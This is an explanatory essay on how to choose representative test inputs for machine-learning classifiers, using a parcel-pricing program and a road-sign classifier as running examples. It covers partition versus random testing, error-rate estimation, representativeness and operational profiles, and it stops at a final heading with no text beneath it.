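# Selecting representative test inputs for machine-learning systems

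## What a test input has to stand for

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Almost no program has few enough possible inputs to try them all, so a tester tries some and draws a conclusion about the rest. Software engineers have well-established methods of choosing those inputs for programs that people write by hand. Machine-learning systems, such as image classifiers and chatbots, learn their behaviour from examples, and Felderer and Ramler (2021) found in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* that comparable methods for these systems had yet to emerge.

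### A program with written rules

A parcel-pricing program might read weights from a scale, in whole grams from 1 to 30,000. Parcels up to 2,000 grams cost €5, heavier ones up to 10,000 grams cost €9, and the program refuses anything above that. These rules are the program's *specification*, a statement of what it should do and on which inputs, made independently of the program. The 30,000 possible weights are its *input space*. A *test case* is an input together with the output that counts as correct, such as 1,500 grams and €5. The *oracle* is whatever the tester uses to decide that €5 is correct, here the price list.

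Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, give a precise version. They treat a specification S as a set of input-output pairs. A program fails on an input x if x occurs in S but the program's output y does not make a pair (x, y) that belongs to S. If x occurs in no pair, the program may do anything, even run forever, and it still has not failed. A weight of minus 40 grams has no entry on the price list, so no response to it counts as a failure. (They use "test case" for the input alone. The wider sense, with the expected output included, is the one that Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) use in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*.)

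The tester can also use the price list to choose which weights to try, taking one from the middle of each band and the weights on either side of each boundary. That gives 1,000, 2,000, 2,001, 6,000, 10,000, 10,001 and 20,000 grams, or seven test cases for 30,000 inputs. This approach assumes that the program handles all the weights in a band alike, so that one can stand for the others. Testers call such a group an *equivalence class*. The assumption is well supported here because the pricing rule makes no distinction within a band, and anyone who suspects that the programmer made one by mistake can check the source code.

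### What changes when the behaviour comes from examples

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph from a car's camera and names the road sign in it. To build it, developers gathered photographs, people labelled them with the right sign, and a training algorithm adjusted the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs mostly matched the labels. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, a survey of testing methods by Ben Braiek and Khomh, describes this as a move from deduction, where programmers write the rules, to induction, where training infers them from data. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (Giray, 2020) describes training as a search through a large space of candidate programs for one that scores well.

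Under the definition that Frankl and colleagues use, the labelled photographs cannot serve as the specification, even though they too are a list of input-output pairs. A new photograph is not in the list, so the classifier could mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign without failing, and new photographs are the ones the developers care about. They could write "name the sign correctly" as a requirement, but that would not settle whether the classifier has to read a sign half covered in snow or a picture of a sign on the back of a lorry. The problem has persisted since these surveys appeared, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) still starts its account of testing from the absence of any complete specification for learned components.

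Testers can still have an oracle, but supplying its answers takes time and money. A person can look at a photograph and name the sign, and companies often pay labelling firms for this work, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers. Other tasks need specialists. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, studied models that detect security holes in code, where checking an answer may take a security analyst. For road signs, a person can supply the right answer before the classifier runs, so Marijan and Gotlieb's claim that nobody can specify a learned system's output in advance is too strong there. The practical limit is the *labelling budget*, the number of inputs whose correct outputs the tester has the resources to establish.

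The input space is no longer a useful guide. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255, so there are about 10^7,398 possible inputs. Nearly all of them are coloured static that no camera on a road will ever record. The tester instead needs a *target population*, meaning the inputs about which the test should support a conclusion, along with how often each kind occurs. A target population hardly mattered for the parcel program, because seven test cases covered every weight, common or rare.

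Testers can read the code that runs the network, but the conditions that separate one sign from another are in the trained parameters, which do not show which photographs the network handles alike. An equivalence class such as "stop signs in daylight" is therefore a guess that is often wrong.

### Two meanings of "testing"

The two fields that might solve this problem use the word "testing" differently. Software engineers test to reveal defects, while machine-learning practitioners test to measure accuracy on *held-out data*, labelled examples kept out of training. Felderer and Ramler warn readers about the double meaning, as do Marijan and Gotlieb. The two literatures are far apart. The survey by Zhang and colleagues defines machine-learning testing as any activity designed to reveal bugs, and it leaves out papers on accuracy measures and cross-validation because those already have a long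 research history.

The same survey does set out what the accuracy measurement is for. Let D be the distribution of future inputs, h(x) the model's output for an input x, and c(x) the correct output. The correctness of the model is the probability that the two agree:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from D.

Future inputs are not available, so practitioners take m held-out examples x₁, …, xₘ with labels y₁, …, yₘ and compute the share that the model gets right:

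Ê(h) = (1/m) × (the number of i for which h(xᵢ) = yᵢ).

Ê(h), the error on the m test examples, is informative about the error over D only if those examples came from D. The calculation is the same wherever they came from, so a tester can compute Ê(h) to four decimal places on photographs from a single sunny week even if D includes other weather.

A failing input also means something different in the two fields. In conventional software, any wrong output is a defect that somebody should fix. Felderer and Ramler point out that a system with 99% accuracy goes wrong about once in a hundred runs, and that its developers accept this from the start. An engineer looking for defects would treat one misread sign as a finding, while someone measuring accuracy would just add it to the error count.

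*AI Assurance* (2026) reserves "test" for a pass-or-fail check on a single case and "evaluation" for a score over a whole dataset, and it ranks confusing the two among the most consequential terminology errors in AI engineering. The distinction is useful for deciding which tools to buy but does not help much with choosing inputs, because a scored dataset can be used either to expose failures or to estimate how common they are, and these two uses call for different inputs.

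### Finding failures and estimating their rate

*Failure finding* aims to expose as many wrong outputs as possible, while *performance estimation* aims to estimate how often the system fails on the target population. This distinction predates the current wave of machine learning. Frankl and colleagues called the two approaches debug testing and operational testing, and set out the case for each. A debug tester chooses inputs that seem likely to cause failures and may find many, but time spent repairing them is wasted if they almost never occur in real use. An operational tester draws inputs with the frequencies of real use, so the most common failures tend to turn up first, and the results also provide an estimate of reliability. The quality of that estimate depends on how well the tester knows real use. Frankl and colleagues analyzed mathematically which approach leaves a program more reliable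 once developers have repaired every failure found, and they constructed cases in which each does better.

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), which brought operational testing to neural networks, lists the usual reasons for preferring debug testing: software should be correct in every context, testers often lack precise data on how it is used, and rare bugs must be found in systems that need high reliability. The first reason is much weaker for a classifier that everyone expects to be wrong occasionally, but the other two still apply.

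To illustrate the conflict, suppose the road-sign tester has a *pool*, a collection of inputs to choose from, of 100,000 unlabelled photographs that reflects what the cars will meet. The classifier misreads 2% of the 90,000 daytime photographs (1,800) and 20% of the 10,000 night photographs (2,000). That makes 3,800 failures, an overall error rate of 3.8%. The tester knows none of these error rates and can get labels for only 200 photographs. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) describes the same set-up, in which people label a small subset of a large body of real data by hand.

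| How the tester spends 200 labels | Failures to expect | Error rate read straight off the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 day, 20 night, as in the pool | 7.6 | 3.8% |
| 100 day, 100 night | 22 | 11% |
| 200 night | 40 | 20% |
| 200 day | 4 | 2% |

A tester who wants failures to study can get about 40 by using 200 night photographs, but that set would suggest an error rate more than five times the true one. A set that mirrors the pool gives the right rate on average but yields only seven or eight failures. About half of those come from its 20 night photographs, which is too few to work out what goes wrong in the dark. An all-daytime set is bad for both finding failures and estimating the error rate, and it would make the classifier look best.

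Experiments on real models show the same thing more strongly. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of choosing inputs, with budgets of 50 to 200 labels, on images, text and Android apps. In the 22 classification settings, distance-based surprise adequacy found the most failures. This method picks inputs whose internal activity in the network lies far from anything in training. It found about 105 misclassified inputs on average, compared with about 16 for random selection. It also gave the worst estimate of accuracy, off by 73 percentage points, while random selection gave the best, off by about 2. The error was so large largely because accuracy was estimated directly from the chosen inputs, and with an average budget of 125 labels, roughly five in every six of them were failures.

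The two aims conflict most when the tester uses the sample's raw error rate as the estimate, and correcting that rate can reduce the conflict. In the example with 100 daytime and 100 night photographs, weighting the two results by 0.9 and 0.1 brings the expected estimate back from 11% to 3.8%, and the sample still exposes about 22 failures. Guerriero and colleagues built a method on this principle, which favours inputs that look likely to fail and then adjusts the estimate to account for that selection. In their experiments it exposed 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods, with estimates of similar precision. Asgari and colleagues describe the two aims as "complementary but often conflicting", which seems about right. No correction would work for the set of 200 night photographs, because it contains no information about daytime performance.

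### The problem as Felderer and Ramler put it

All of this assumes that somebody knew to separate day from night. Felderer and Ramler describe a problem at the step before that. They argue that people cannot understand or interpret a learned system because nobody has specifications or requirements for it, and that "identifying and selecting representative inputs to construct meaningful test cases" therefore remains an open challenge.

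They argue that the difficulty of understanding a neural network matters even in black-box testing, which engineers routinely do without looking at a program's insides. Black-box testers normally learn what they need to know about the system from a specification. Without one, the only record of the rules is the trained model, which nobody can read.

The argument holds, but it treats two gaps as one, the lack of a specification and the lack of understanding of the model. A tester needs a specification to know which inputs matter and what counts as correct, and needs some understanding of the model to justify letting one input stand for many. The tester of the parcel program had both, but one does not provide the other. A complete written specification of road-sign recognition would not make a network's numbers any more readable. Anyone can read a small decision tree, which is also a learned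 model, and see which inputs it handles alike, but reading it doesn't show which inputs will turn up on the road or what the right answers are.

Felderer and Ramler support their statement with a survey by Ben Braiek and Khomh, who write that supervised training assumes the training, validation and test data are all representative samples of the underlying problem. The average error on the training data approximates the true error only if those data are distributed much as real inputs are, which Ben Braiek and Khomh consider "often out of reach in real-world scenarios". The same condition applies to an error rate computed on held-out data. They add that a larger dataset gives a better approximation, but that labelling by hand is slow, expensive and prone to mistakes. More data improve the approximation only if they are drawn from the target population, so a million more daytime photographs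 would not help a tester estimate the error rate at night.

Many testing tools create artificial inputs by slightly altering a real image to provoke an error. The alterations are usually too small to see, because a person would have to check the correct answer again after a visible change. The work an oracle requires therefore affects which inputs get made. Ben Braiek and Khomh warn that this approach can produce odd or simplified images unlike those the system will receive in use.

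The road-sign tester is better off than most, since photographs usually include the time they were taken, and sorting 100,000 of them into day and night takes almost no effort. But the tester can't tell from the pool whether that is the division that matters most. Rain, low sun, dirty lenses, faded paint, stickers and foreign sign designs could all matter, alone or together. Ten such yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, about five times the number of labels in the budget.

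## Why one input cannot safely stand for its neighbours

Sorting photographs into 1,024 groups helps only if a tester can learn something about the rest of a group by testing one photograph from it. Seven weights seemed enough to test the parcel program's 30,000, but nearly all of that reduction depended on an assumption about the price bands. Without the assumption, seven passing tests are weak evidence. If the program mispriced 48% of all weights, seven weights drawn at random would still all pass about 1% of the time, so a tester who wants 99% confidence could rule out only failure rates above 48%.

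### Classes that pass or fail together

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calls a class of inputs *homogeneous* if the program succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. The *uniformity assumption* is that every class is homogeneous. If it holds, one test per class is enough to detect any failure.

A small coding mistake can make the program treat one weight differently from the rest of its band. Suppose the parcel programmer wrote "under 2,000 grams" where the price list has "up to 2,000 grams". The program then charges €9 for a parcel of exactly 2,000 grams and the right price for the other 1,999 weights in the band, so a test at 1,000 grams passes. Boundary-value testing adds the inputs on and next to each boundary, which is why the seven weights included 2,000 and 2,001. *Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains that this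 practice is based on programmers' tendency to shift a boundary by a small amount, as when a search through a list misses the first or last item. The choice of boundary values therefore depends on knowing which mistakes programmers tend to make, as well as on the price list.

A tester can always repair a bad class afterwards by splitting it. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow, an image they take from the cartoonist Walt Kelly. Any program has a finite number of faults, so some division of the inputs would expose them all, but nobody can identify that division before finding the faults.

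### Tests that would prove a program correct

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can show absence after all. Their proof depends on two properties of a *test criterion*, meaning the rule that a set of tests has to satisfy, such as "one weight from each price band". Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey, explain them as follows:

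- A criterion is *reliable* if its test sets all agree: when the program passes one set that satisfies the criterion, it passes every such set.
- A criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion reveals it.

Suppose a program passes one test set chosen under a criterion that is both valid and reliable. If the program had an error, validity would guarantee that another test set meeting the criterion exposes it. But reliability guarantees that a program that passes one such set passes them all, so the program has no error.

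Such a criterion is hard to find. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement, every condition or every path is usually not enough. A program that squares a number when it should double it may have only one path, yet it gives the right answer for 0 and 2. In 1976 William Howden showed that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements.

Zhu, Hall and May credit Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand with observing that, for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. Suppose a criterion for the faulty parcel program allows only parcels above 10,000 grams. The criterion is not valid, because no such parcel can expose the mistake at 2,000 grams. Every test set that meets it therefore passes, which makes the criterion reliable, so consistent test results alone are weak evidence that a program is correct.

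In *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) proposed working with parts of the input space instead. Their *revealing subdomain* is what Hamlet and Taylor call a homogeneous class. A tester who can argue that one region is revealing needs only one test there, regardless of how the program behaves elsewhere.

Hamlet and Taylor worked out one possible complete set of such classes. Inputs belong to the same class if the program gives them the same output and the specification also requires the same output for them. In the faulty parcel program, one class contains the weights for which the program correctly charges €5, and another contains the single weight for which it charges €9 instead of €5. The inputs in each class either all pass or all fail, so testing one input from every class would show whether the program is correct.

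The tester cannot pick a weight from the mismatched overlap without already knowing that the overlap contains one. The program is correct exactly when all the mismatched overlaps are empty, and showing this takes a proof. Hamlet and Taylor give the example of a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. If a tester enters an equilateral triangle and the program prints "equilateral", it might still print "equilateral" for some isosceles triangle. In practice, testers work with imperfect classes and have to ask how much those help.

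### Random tests against one test per class

Random testing ignores classes and draws from the whole input space. If the program fails on a share θ of the inputs, the chance that n independent random tests find at least one failure is

P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

Now divide the input space into n classes and draw one input from each. If the failure rate inside class i is θᵢ, the chance becomes

P(classes) = 1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ),

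where ∏ multiplies the terms for all n classes together.

With 20 tests and a failure rate of 1%, random testing has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%, probability of finding at least one failure. If the inputs are divided into 20 classes and one is tested from each, the probability depends on where the failures lie.

| Division into 20 classes | Chance that one test per class finds a failure |
|---|---|
| Equal classes, failures spread evenly | 18.2% |
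| Equal classes, all failures in one of them | 20% |
| One class contains exactly the failing 1% of inputs | 100% |
| One class contains 95% of the inputs, including all the failures | 1.1% |

When all the failures are in one of 20 equal classes, that class has 5% of the inputs and a failure rate of one in five, so a single test there is only slightly more likely to find a failure than 20 random tests. In the last row, 19 of the 20 tests go to classes with no failures.

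Hamlet and Taylor found that, in the simplest model, testing one input from each class is only modestly better than running the same number of random tests. With 25 equal classes, a failure rate of 1% and every failure in one class, random testing is 89% as likely to find a failure. With 100 equal classes, the failures could fill one class exactly, so testing one input from each class would be certain to find a failure, while 100 random tests would find one 63% of the time.

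Hamlet and Taylor were following up simulations that Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos had published in 1984. In those simulations, random testing and testing by class were nearly equally effective, even though a few classes almost always failed and the rest seldom did, which seems to favour testing by class. In one case, 32 random tests matched 25 tests spread over classes. Hamlet and Taylor varied how many classes failed and how homogeneous the classes were, and in these trials random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing by class. The ratio fell to 77% when they made random inputs less likely to land in the failure-prone classes. Homogeneity mattered less than expected. In a separate experiment, they widened the range of failure rates in the failure-prone classes from 90–100% to 20–100%, which reduced the effectiveness of testing by class by at most 22%.

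They concluded that classes help only by sending more tests to places where failures are likely. A few classes with unusually high failure rates help more than many neatly defined ones with ordinary rates. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code written by the least experienced programmer, code with a history of failure, or code that makes a designer uneasy.

These are simulations with assumed failure rates, and Hamlet and Taylor say that only empirical studies can validate them. They also note that the average failure rate in the Duran and Ntafos model, about 4%, is much too high for released software. That rate is close to the road-sign classifier's 3.8%, so the model may suit learned systems better than the programs it was built for.

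In *Proportional sampling strategy*, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) report a proof that only one way of dividing tests among classes is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures lie, and that is to give each class a number of tests proportional to its size. For the road-sign pool, this means 180 daytime and 20 night photographs. The gain is small. In trials on published programs with planted errors, a refined version of the strategy improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at best. Chen and colleagues do not call the strategy optimal, and they assume that the tester has no idea where the failures are. A road-sign tester who suspects the night photographs can do better by testing more of them, as the even split did when it found 22 failures.

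Frankl and colleagues call random testing a "surprisingly good competitor" to testing by class, though seldom better. They add that one can construct cases where testing by class finds failures much more readily. Nobody knows how often such cases occur in practice.

*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares random testing with an idealised systematic method that knows the perfectly homogeneous classes and tests each exactly once. It measures confidence as the share x of all inputs that lie in classes with at least one test. On average, the systematic method reaches x later than random testing if each of its tests takes more than 1/(e·x·(1 − x)) times as long as a random test, where e is about 2.718. For x = 90% the factor is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic method is slower when each of its tests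 takes more than 41 milliseconds.

That result matters less when people supply the answers, because the time per test includes checking the output, which both methods require. If a person takes ten seconds to label a photograph, finding the classes would have to add more than 30 seconds per photograph before random testing became more efficient. Slow labelling is a good reason to look for useful classes, provided they can be found.

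### Why trained models break the assumption

The road-sign tester can group photographs by their correct label, putting all the stop signs together. This supplies one of the two groupings in Hamlet and Taylor's construction, but the mismatched overlaps are not empty because the classifier reads some stop signs as speed limits. Machine-learning practitioners routinely count such cases in a table called a confusion matrix. Dividing by time of day does not produce homogeneous classes either, since 2% of the daytime photographs fail. A tester who tried one daytime and one night photograph would see both pass 78% of the time (0.98 × 0.80), although the classifier misreads 20% of night photographs.

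The specification of a learned system is usually too general to supply finer classes. Zhu, Liu and colleagues looked at typical requirements, such as identifying a person by comparing a picture with a database of faces, and found that engineers cannot refine them to the level of detail needed to design test cases and check results.

For ordinary programs, the source code is another place to find classes. Testers can group the inputs that follow the same path through its branches. A standard image classifier performs the same sequence of calculations on every photograph, so this method would put all 100,000 in one class. Zhu, Liu and colleagues note that tests built on the conditions in code can be adapted to decision trees but not to neural networks. (Some researchers use the activity of individual neurons as a substitute for branches.)

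Boundary values have a similar problem, because no programmer wrote the boundary between a stop sign and a speed limit sign. There is also no known list of errors that training tends to produce, comparable to programmers' off-by-one errors. Zhu, Liu and colleagues leave open which errors are common and how they would appear in the finished model. Training also often starts from random numbers, which can significantly affect the result. A class that happened to be homogeneous for one version of the classifier may not be for the next, even if the developers retrain it on the same photographs.

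Adversarial examples are the clearest violation of the uniformity assumption. Felderer and Ramler describe them as a type of bug unseen in conventional software, in which a change to an image or recording that a person barely notices, if at all, causes a severe misclassification. For example, a classifier might recognise a photograph of a stop sign but misclassify a copy with a little noise added. Any sensible tester would put the two in the same class of test inputs, because no rule about road signs distinguishes them. The parcel program also treats neighbours differently at 2,000 and 2,001 grams, but the price list calls for that difference, whereas the two photographs have the same correct answer. Making the classes narrower does not guarantee that these errors will stop.

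People find adversarial examples by searching for a change that causes an error, so these examples do not show how often ordinary photographs behave like this. Two similar pictures taken on the road may nearly always get the same answer. Classes can also be useful for estimating an error rate even if they are not homogeneous. Neither the daytime nor the night class was homogeneous in the earlier example, but weighting their results by 0.9 and 0.1 still worked. This estimate required the correct shares and many photographs from each class, rather than one photograph to stand for the rest.

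Overlapping conditions greatly increase the number of labels needed. If every night photograph passed and every rainy one failed, a photograph of a rainy night would have to both pass and fail. Hamlet and Taylor point out that overlapping classes can be homogeneous only if their results agree wherever they overlap. The usual remedy is to make each combination a separate class, so ten conditions produce 1,024 classes. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate in just one class is below 1% takes 459 random tests without a failure. Doing that for all 1,024 would take about 470,000 labels, far more than the tester's 200. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of classes by covering only small combinations, such as pairs of conditions, but it does not make those classes homogeneous.

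### What a specification and a readable model would each provide

Felderer and Ramler say that missing specifications lead to poor understanding, which makes representative inputs hard to choose. Hamlet and Taylor's two ways of grouping inputs can be used to check this claim. Grouping inputs by their required output is possible only with a specification. Running the model shows its actual output for any one input, but describing all the inputs that get the same output is possible only if someone can interpret the model.

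Suppose a model is readable but has no specification, such as a small decision tree that answers "stop" for any red, eight-sided sign, even one outside a restaurant. The tree alone doesn't show whether this is a failure, but a reader who knows about roads would probably spot the problem and look for advertisements of that shape. This amounts to suspicion testing, and it works because the reader has an unwritten specification in mind.

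Conversely, suppose the parcel company replaces its program with a neural network trained on old invoices. The price list is still a complete specification, and the network is still unreadable. Seven weights no longer suffice, because the network might misprice a parcel of 1,437 grams for no reason anyone could have anticipated. But a script can look up the right price for every weight, so the tester can run all 30,000. With a larger input space, the tester could run millions of random inputs instead. Hamlet and Taylor say random testing on such a scale is impractical without an oracle that judges the results mechanically.

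A specification and a readable model can therefore each help without the other. The specification probably helps more, at least when a computer can apply it, because it removes the limit on labels, while a readable model only helps the tester use a limited number of labels better.

The parcel network is also a counterexample to the first step in Felderer and Ramler's explanation, because it has a complete specification but nobody can understand how it works. The step holds if "understand" means knowing what the system is supposed to do, but then the difficulty of interpreting a neural network is irrelevant to the explanation.

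Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They argue that it is needed when a problem is incompletely stated. Safety is one of their examples. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so nobody can write all the tests a semi-autonomous car would require. If the system can explain its reasoning, a person can at least judge whether that reasoning is sound.

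"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" distinguishes incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. Incompleteness introduces a bias of unknown size. With only 200 labels, the road-sign tester's error rate is uncertain, but the tester can work out the margin. If the company collected its photographs before the first snowfall, the problem statement is also incomplete, and the tester cannot calculate the error rate in snow from those photographs. If an explanation revealed that the classifier relies on a dark background around the sign, the tester would have a reason to collect photographs of signs against snow.

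Doshi-Velez and Kim make an argument but report no experiment on choosing tests, and they acknowledge that researchers hardly agree on what interpretability is or how to measure it. They also say that some systems, such as postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use. The second reason weakens Felderer and Ramler's case, because it implies that a good record can justify trust in a system whose reasoning nobody has examined.

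### Ordinary software and random samples

Ordinary software often lacks a proper specification too, so one might object that none of this is special to machine learning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues list incomplete specifications among the familiar uncertainties of traditional development, along with users who do not know what they want until they see the product. Hamlet and Taylor wrote in 1990 that typically no oracle exists, and called research on usable formal specifications "of the first importance for testing".

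When requirements are vague, testers of ordinary software can read the code, find a branch and ask the programmer what it is for. Informal requirements are also easier to work with when each step is simple. Zhu, Liu and colleagues observe that the short narratives many teams use as requirements describe fairly simple computations, and are not enough for deriving test cases or checking results when the computation is as complicated as recognising a face.

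Random sampling poses a more serious challenge to Felderer and Ramler. With an oracle and a pool that matches the target population, a tester can estimate the error rate by counting errors in a random sample, without classes, a written specification or a look inside the model. The sample may by chance contain too many or too few night photographs, but the tester can calculate how far such imbalances are likely to shift the estimate. Choosing representative inputs for estimating an error rate therefore does not have to wait for interpretable models.

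Random sampling requires many tests when the error rate has to be very low. If 200 random photographs were all handled correctly, the tester could be 99% confident that the error rate was below 2.3%. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that the same confidence in a rate below one in a million requires about 4.6 million successful tests. They add that one passing test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only in a rate below about 1 in 25, and that choosing the classes cleverly cannot make up for having so few tests. But they also consider classes the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures, which a random sample may not reveal before the system is in use. A tester worried about one particular disaster, such as a stop sign read as a motorway sign, should test for it directly.

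Random sampling also depends on how well the available data represent the problem. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, observes that the data serve as the oracle in machine learning and do not always represent the problem correctly. One of Seca's examples is a sample of voters that includes only people with landlines. Drawing at random from that sample reproduces its bias, because voters without landlines can never be selected.

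Building a better pool requires knowing how people will use the system. Chen and colleagues explain that this is hard even for ordinary software, because a new product has no record of use, usage changes over time, and different users behave differently. They quote the testing author Boris Beizer, who wrote that where there is no rational basis for predicting the users, "it isn't even random testing, it's arbitrary testing". A hundred thousand photographs from German motorways could support a good estimate for German motorways, but using the same photographs for cars sold in Norway would be arbitrary testing. Testers therefore have to decide which roads the sample should represent before they draw it.

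## Writing down what the inputs must represent

Suppose the road-sign company chooses German motorways, and its tester wants a representative set of 200 photographs. The tester cannot tell from the word "representative" alone which ones to pick. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), asked on his blog for the definition he uses in his books, replied that he did not think a formal one existed. He suggested calling a sample representative if it is useful for representing the population, so whether a sample is representative depends on what it is for.

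In 1979 and 1980, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four articles on how people use the phrase "representative sampling". *Statistics and language* counts nine definitions in them, while *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) uses six. One is a claim made without evidence, and another is a vague label that the writer later explains by describing the sampling method. Each of the other four gives a tester a different instruction for choosing inputs.

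### Four sets of 200 photographs

Assume that the tester's pool, nine-tenths of it daytime photographs, shows 20 kinds of sign, some much rarer than others.

| Meaning of "representative" | How the tester picks 200 | What the set looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A miniature of the pool | Match the pool's shares | 180 day, 20 night |
| Coverage of every kind of case | Five of each kind of sign by day and five by night | 100 day, 100 night |
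| Typical cases | The ten most ordinary photographs of each kind of sign | Nearly all daytime, with clean signs in clear view |
| Selection free of bias | Draw at random from all 100,000 | Usually 12 to 28 night, the rest day |

The miniature is the oldest of these ideas in statistics. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace it to Anders Kiær, who proposed it to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. They point out that no sample can match its population in every respect, because every characteristic and every combination of characteristics would have to match, and nobody can check them all. Some early samplers hoped that a sample matched on known characteristics would also match on unknown ones. This works when the characteristics are closely related, as the lengths of people's left and right arms are, but most are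 much less closely related. A tester who hand-picked 180 daytime and 20 night photographs could still have far too few signs with stickers on them.

Coverage helps with rare cases. If one kind of sign appears in one photograph per thousand, a miniature of 200 will probably contain none, while the coverage set has ten. Machine-learning researchers seem to prefer the coverage meaning of "representative". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 140 papers that introduced datasets at two conferences in 2021, and found the idea of coverage in 61% of the papers at one and 84% at the other. They found the idea of a miniature in 14% and 31%. A tester who downloads a "representative" dataset therefore has reason to suspect that it is varied but has the wrong proportions, so that its raw error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate in real use.

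Typical cases are useful for explaining a system but poor for testing it, because they leave out the night photographs and damaged signs that cause many of the failures. The all-daytime set that made the classifier look best had a similar gap. The choice of what counts as typical can also hide an exclusion. Chasalow and Levy describe how *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, sought a city as representative as possible of American life but left the town's Black residents out of its results.

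Freedom from bias, by contrast, describes how the tester chose the photographs. A random draw might contain only 12 night photographs, while a biased choice might contain exactly 20. Someone who replied to Gelman quoted the statistician Alan Stuart, who said the central paradox of sampling is that nobody can tell from a sample alone whether it is free of selection bias. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman avoided the problem by defining a representative *method* instead of a representative sample. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) describe his paper as the usual starting point of modern sampling theory.

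Neyman also showed that a miniature may not give the best estimate. His rule divides the sample in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its results. For a group with error rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.14 for the daytime photographs and 0.4 for the night ones. The rule gives about 152 daytime and 48 night photographs. With the two results weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate has a standard error of 1.17 percentage points, compared with 1.30 for the miniature, and the tester can expect about 13 failures instead of eight. However, the tester needs a rough idea of the error rates beforehand. The same reply to Gelman asked whether it would be fair to call such a sample unrepresentative when it gives the more precise answer.

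Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose replacing the word with properties that people can measure. For coverage, one measure is the entropy of the sample,

C = −∑ sᵢ ln sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share of the sample in group i. It is highest when all groups are equally large. For day and night, the miniature scores 0.33 and the even split 0.69. A likeness measure compares the sample's shares with the pool's. Here the miniature has a distance of zero, while the even split is off by 0.4, since half its photographs are from the night instead of a tenth. The set that does better on one measure does worse on the other.

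They found a similar conflict in an experiment with census data from California. A model trained to predict income from a miniature sample made almost the same average error as one trained on all the data (0.7915 against 0.7912). A sample that favoured unusual people raised the error to 0.8321 but cut a measure of disparity in the predictions for White and Native American people from 0.24 to 0.16. The experiment shows that the choice of sample can matter even with 31,306 examples, but these were training samples, so it does not show which test set is better.

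### Populations and lists of uses

All four rules need a description of what the sample is supposed to represent. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies including Airbus, Renault and Thales, puts this first of three sampling steps: deciding the objectives and the population, preparing a sampling plan, and evaluating the plan.

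"German motorways" is too vague for a target population. The tester also has to specify the months, the camera model and what counts as one case. A car in a traffic jam may photograph the same sign hundreds of times, and that sign would then count hundreds of times in an error rate per photograph but only once in an error rate per sign passed. Writing down the population settles such questions, but the tester still has to find out how often each kind of input occurs and what the correct answers are. The population also consists of future inputs, while the pool was recorded in the past. Felderer and Ramler note that historical data do not fully represent future data, which is one reason they recommend also testing systems in use.

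For ordinary software, engineers get the input frequencies from a standard document called an *operational profile*. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines it as a specification of a program's inputs and how often each occurs relative to the others. Testers choose cases in those proportions and continue until they have the desired confidence that the failure rate is low enough. Before testing, they must decide what counts as a significant failure, what the profile is, and what failure rate is acceptable.

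*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams, 2014), a tutorial based on John Musa's courses, explains how to write an operational profile, which lists a system's operations and the probability of each. Engineers identify everyone and everything that can start an operation, list the operations, and review the list with experts. They then find out how often each operation occurs and divide that count by the total for all operations. System logs and business data can supply the counts. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred operations, and each operation takes about half an hour of staff time.

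The tutorial's example is a telephone service that forwards calls. Voice calls answered by a customer without a pager account for 21% of use, so they get 105 of the 500 tests, while fax calls get 85. Adding a subscriber, deleting a subscriber and recovering from a hardware failure are so rare that their shares round to zero tests. These operations still need testing before release, so the next step gives every operation at least one test.

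### Rare cases with severe consequences

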